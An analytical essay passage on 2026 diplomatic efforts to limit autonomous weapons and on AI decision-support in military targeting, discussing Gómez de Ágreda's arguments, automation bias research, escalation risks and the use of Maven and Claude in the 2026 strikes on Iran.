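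But five members left the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal during a war under the treaty's terms, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty makes no provision for this.

The withdrawals support Gómez de Ágreda's doubts about bans, but they do not show that limits work better. Russia had accepted the 1996 protocol and still mined huge areas of Ukraine, including farmland. How much a government expects to need the weapon seems to matter most, whatever kind of rule it has signed.

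### The talks of 2026

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group in Geneva adopted a weakened report on autonomous weapons, a discouraging result for supporters of limits as well as supporters of a ban. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that American and Russian diplomats revised the text in the last 15 hours, according to anonymous sources. They deleted even a very mild limit, the requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

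The convention's members met again in November for a review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 states backed the move towards regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

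*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) contains the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, diplomats were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the diplomats had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions. The members agreed to continue until 2028, by consensus, with no commitment that the result will be binding.

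Gómez de Ágreda was right that a ban could not be achieved in this forum, but neither could the regulation he had called realistic. Russia rejected both "restrictions" and "prohibitions". Stanciuc writes that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block it. In December 2024, it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. In 2025, the United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution, but more than 150 states still supported it. These votes show that most governments want to go further, but the resolutions do not oblige them to.

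Spain hosted the third summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. About 85 delegations attended, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026). The final declaration calls for risk assessments before deployment, legal reviews of weapons that use AI, and clear chains of command so that someone is always responsible. This is close to what Gómez de Ágreda has asked for. Although the declaration is not binding, only 35 countries signed it, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine but not the United States or China. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the equivalent document in Seoul in 2024.

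Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out of such a treaty, and South Korea might too. That weakens the practical case for limits, because a weaker rule makes sense as a concession to states that would otherwise refuse to sign, and these states have refused the weaker rule as well. The concession might still win over France, which wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions in Geneva, and Germany, which preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

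## AI in military decisions: perception, deference and speed

Even a worldwide treaty limiting autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends targets to a human pilot. In *Más que robots asesinos*, an article published by a Chilean military research centre in September 2024, Gómez de Ágreda argues that such software raises a more important problem than autonomous weapons do. He warns that commanders can lose control of their decisions while still giving every order themselves.

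### Lethality and control

For Gómez de Ágreda, autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in how much of the decision stays with a person. Lethality cannot set them apart, he writes, because any soldier knows that war kills people. He thinks films have led people to focus on the Terminator, the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger played, and overlook Skynet, the self-aware computer system that built it.

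He compares targeting software with the "fire and forget" missiles that air forces have used for decades, which steer themselves after launch. Such a missile takes over a manual skill, but the pilot has already chosen the target. With targeting software, a person still pulls the trigger, but the software does much of the judging about whom to attack and when. That judgement has a strong ethical and legal component. He therefore wants rules for decision support that stop operators from merely carrying out a machine's choices.

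His main example is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. He stresses that a person approved the target, the weapon and the time of each attack. But the software had already done the analysis behind all three, and the operator often had only seconds to confirm. He adds that the algorithm had calculated that the best time to attack a man was when he was at home with his family. Attacking then reduced the risk of hitting the wrong man but raised the risk to the target's relatives.

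That last detail is doubtful. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who revealed Lavender in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, quoted intelligence officers who said the army bombed men at home because it was easier. A separate program alerted them when a man arrived home. On this account, officers chose the policy and used software to apply it to thousands of people. The Israeli army denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack and described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence. By attributing the choice to the algorithm, Gómez de Ágreda passes a human decision on to a machine, as he warns commanders not to do.

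He sets three conditions for a human decision to count. The person must decide at the ethically significant moment, use criteria that the system has not biased, and have enough time. That moment may come well before anyone fires, provided someone can still cancel the attack if circumstances change. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the operator usually learns about the target from the same system that recommends attacking it.

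Gómez de Ágreda again argues that civilian life could adopt limits first agreed for armed forces, in this case universal limits that protect human agency. He predicts that whatever limits armies reach on the battlefield will probably set the ethical standard for civilian AI. But those limits could be too weak. If armies accept a few seconds of human review as sufficient, a welfare office could cite that precedent to justify an equally brief review when its software refuses someone a benefit.

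### From sensor to order

In January 2024, he explained how software can shape a decision without making it. Soldiers see more and more of the battlefield through sensors and screens, and software selects and combines what appears there. He calls the result a synthetic reality, a picture of the world that machines have partly or wholly generated or altered. He thought the greatest risk came from small changes to a real scene that nobody can distinguish from the rest of it. Such a change only has to go undetected until the person who sees it has made an irreversible decision, even if an investigation later exposes it.

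Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying long pipes at dusk. The image is poor, and the recognition software gives an 80% probability that the lorry is a rocket launcher. A second program finds a report of rocket fire from the same district that morning and puts a red symbol on the map, without the percentage. A captain sees the symbol, a recommended weapon and a warning that the lorry will reach some apartment blocks in 40 seconds. She approves the attack. Two minutes later, a clearer image shows the pipes. The captain made the decision, but she wasn't shown how uncertain the identification was, which might have changed her mind.

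In this example the army has misled itself through poor data and design. An enemy could produce the same result by planting the report of rocket fire. Gómez de Ágreda adds a third danger, that a government will come to believe its own propaganda after sympathisers repeat and embellish it.

As an example, he says that Japan's Total War Research Institute simulated a naval war with the United States during the Second World War and always got a Japanese victory because it kept refloating sunken battleships. He seems to have merged two events. In August 1941, the institute's simulation predicted that Japan would lose, and the government went to war anyway. The refloated ship comes from a navy war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the umpire brought back an aircraft carrier that had been sunk by a dice roll. Gómez de Ágreda suggests that a manual simulation did little harm because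 its makers knew they were cheating. But the officers at the Midway game saw the umpire bring the carrier back, and the navy still kept to its plan and lost four carriers.

The captain in the example might still have asked for another look. Gómez de Ágreda thinks people seldom do, because they regard machines as neutral and almost infallible. He compares military operators with judges who receive a program's advice on whether to release a prisoner. The program can search many similar cases, so the judge is less likely to miss something important. But the judge is also under pressure to agree, because overruling the program means taking on extra responsibility. The captain would bear that responsibility if she refused to attack and rockets then killed people, whereas she could point to the system's advice if she attacked and the lorry turned out to be harmless. She also has much less time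 than a judge, who can usually take hours or days.

An army could reduce this pressure by asking officers to justify approving a recommendation as well as rejecting one. Commanders might resist this partly because it would slow officers down.

### Combining people and machines

Gómez de Ágreda does not want armed forces to give up these tools. In January 2024, he expected the largest gains to come from combining human and artificial intelligence rather than from automating whole missions. In *manned-unmanned teaming*, for example, a crewed aircraft flies with several drones that scout ahead, relay messages, attack, or draw enemy fire away from the pilot. The drones need considerable autonomy because one pilot cannot fly them all. But the pilot still has to supervise them constantly, so Gómez de Ágreda foresaw larger crews or help from the ground.

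Some combinations of human and machine are more intimate, such as displays that soldiers may wear to add information to what they see, and later perhaps implants. It is easier to forget that a picture comes from a machine when it covers the real view than when it appears on a computer terminal. Gómez de Ágreda mentions an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which the army manipulates what its soldiers perceive. His test for such a combination is whether people keep control, can judge without bias and remain responsible. He sets no maximum for the machine's share. He also asks what happens to soldiers who lose these aids when they leave the service, since they may have lost some natural ability by relying on them.

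The 2023 taxonomy by Flores Vivar and colleagues, which Gómez de Ágreda co-wrote, sorts military AI into four uses:

- Software that presents information to help people understand a situation and make decisions, in combat or in logistics.
- Software that produces content to influence an audience, whether friendly or hostile.
- Devices that act directly on human perception, such as virtual reality and, in time, neurotechnology.
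- Software that directs or supports weapons.

The public and regulators have concentrated on weapons, but the three men argue that all four uses deserve similar treatment. This goes too far if it means applying the same rules to a spare-parts forecast and a list of people to bomb. They offer a better criterion in a footnote, where they say that the stage of a decision at which AI comes in matters most, more than how autonomous it is. A simple filter that hides civilian cars from a commander's map could do more harm than a very autonomous navigation system.

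They also worry more about human thinking becoming mechanical than about robots becoming human. They write that people simplify their reasoning to suit the machine. An officer who has spent months looking at red and green symbols might stop asking what else a vehicle could be. This would be hard to detect, because the officer would still approve each attack and feel that the judgement was her own.

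### Does decision support improve judgement?

The case for decision support starts with the quantity of data. In the September 2025 study *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial en la guerra*, León, Ramírez and Gómez de Ágreda write that AI allows analysis and decisions that would be impossible with a human operator's abilities alone. In Revista Española de Defensa (2026), Martínez Morán and colleagues give two Spanish examples. Indra's software predicts equipment failures, and a logistics officer weighs the predictions against the army's priorities. The joint cyberspace command uses AI to find intrusions that no analyst would see, but a person decides whether to counter-attack.

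In both examples, the officers usually have time to check, so these cases are easier than an air strike. Computers may also help when people are under pressure. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They might have held their fire if they had trusted the computer's data more.

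Fifteen years later, an American air-defence crew made the opposite mistake. During the invasion of Iraq, their Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile, and they fired, killing both airmen. Telling officers to trust computers more, or to trust them less, would have prevented only one of these disasters. Officers need to know when a particular system is reliable. Martínez Morán and colleagues also warn that too much trust makes commanders complacent and too little wastes the system's advantages.

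Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people strike this balance in an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could then receive advice from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI system, and change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most.

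This supports Gómez de Ágreda's worry only in part, because some people were too suspicious of the machine. It also suggests that a short introductory course could leave officers more prone to automation bias than no course at all. The experiment cannot establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn could assign the advice at random but not people's existing knowledge of AI, and the well-informed may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public who faced no punishment for a wrong answer, so the fear of being blamed for overruling the system, which Gómez de Ágreda considers so important, was largely missing.

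### Speed and escalation

The need for speed can push people out of decisions even when nobody plans it. If one army needs ten minutes to choose a target and its enemy needs one, the slower army has a strong reason to drop some of its human checks. *Situación y tendencias en el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Foro de Empresas Innovadoras, 2025) describes the same pressure, with more information to handle and less time to decide. Gómez de Ágreda noted in June 2024 that Japan's government was already worried about over-reliance on machines.

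An attack by a swarm of drones is the clearest case. Martínez Morán and colleagues think a commander facing one must either let the machine decide when to kill or keep control and accept greater danger. They suggest that commanders exercise most of their judgement beforehand, by writing the rules for using force, and then supervise the machine with an emergency switch. This resembles Gómez de Ágreda's view that the ethically significant moment may come long before firing. The approach suits a ship's air defences better than a crisis between governments, because in such a crisis nobody can list in advance what an ambiguous signal might mean.

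Flores Vivar and colleagues warn that AI affects deterrence and the likelihood of unintended escalation, but they do not explain how. Korea is a plausible example. In his chapter for the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos, Gómez de Ágreda reports that South Korean planners still want a cyberattack that could stop a North Korean missile before launch. He expects algorithms to help, because South Korea should have data from hundreds of earlier launches. But the government would have to act on a prediction. If the prediction were wrong, South Korea would have attacked the missile forces of a nuclear-armed neighbour that had not intended to fire, and North Korea's leaders might take this for the start of a larger attack.

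A person with time and some independent information can prevent such a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had detected nothing.

Competition over AI could also cause a war directly. In January 2024, Gómez de Ágreda wrote that every armed force wants supremacy in AI, if only to deny it to an opponent. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack first. Its leaders would have to be confident that the lead was close and that bombing could prevent it, and such confidence seems hard to justify. Gómez de Ágreda doubted that supremacy in AI was a valid or achievable idea. León and colleagues reproduce advice from the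 RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that Britain should develop transparency and confidence-building measures with allies and with competitors such as China. These measures could reduce the fear of falling behind, although no government is likely to reveal its best systems.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States used decision support on a very large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a *Washington Post* report that UNDEF's *El ejército estadounidense recurre a la IA para atacar a Irán* summarises. They selected and prioritised targets using Anthropic's AI model Claude and Maven, the Pentagon project that Google had left and for which Palantir now supplies software. Small Wars Journal puts the combined American and Israeli total at over 4,000 targets in the first four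 days.

Maven's advantage is speed. It can process 1,000 satellite images a second, whereas a person needs about ten minutes for one, according to Ara's *Artificial intelligence boosts the killing capacity of the US and Israel* (2026). At that rate, a person would need almost seven days without sleep to match one second of Maven's processing. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said on 11 March that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. According to ITMania, a Romanian technology site, he insisted that people would always make the final decision about what to strike.

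These people may have had enough time despite the pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners may have studied many of the targets before the war. Even a small error rate still matters at this scale, because a system that identified targets correctly 99% of the time would make about ten mistakes in a list of 1,000.

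One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (Howard, 2026) attributes the strike to outdated data. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026).

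On 21 September, three American senators asked for official investigations. Their request does not prove the allegations, as Ruiz (2026) cautions in *La guerra algorítmica y los límites de la decisión humana*. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Outdated data can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the US government blamed old maps. Maven may have made such a mistake more likely by giving officers many more targets to check, or it may have had nothing to do with the attack on the school. Gómez de Ágreda set out his three conditions before the war, but they suggest that investigators should ask how long the reviewers had, whether anyone could still cancel the attack, and above all where the reviewers got their information. More time would not have helped if they checked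 the school against the same outdated records that were used to put it on the list.
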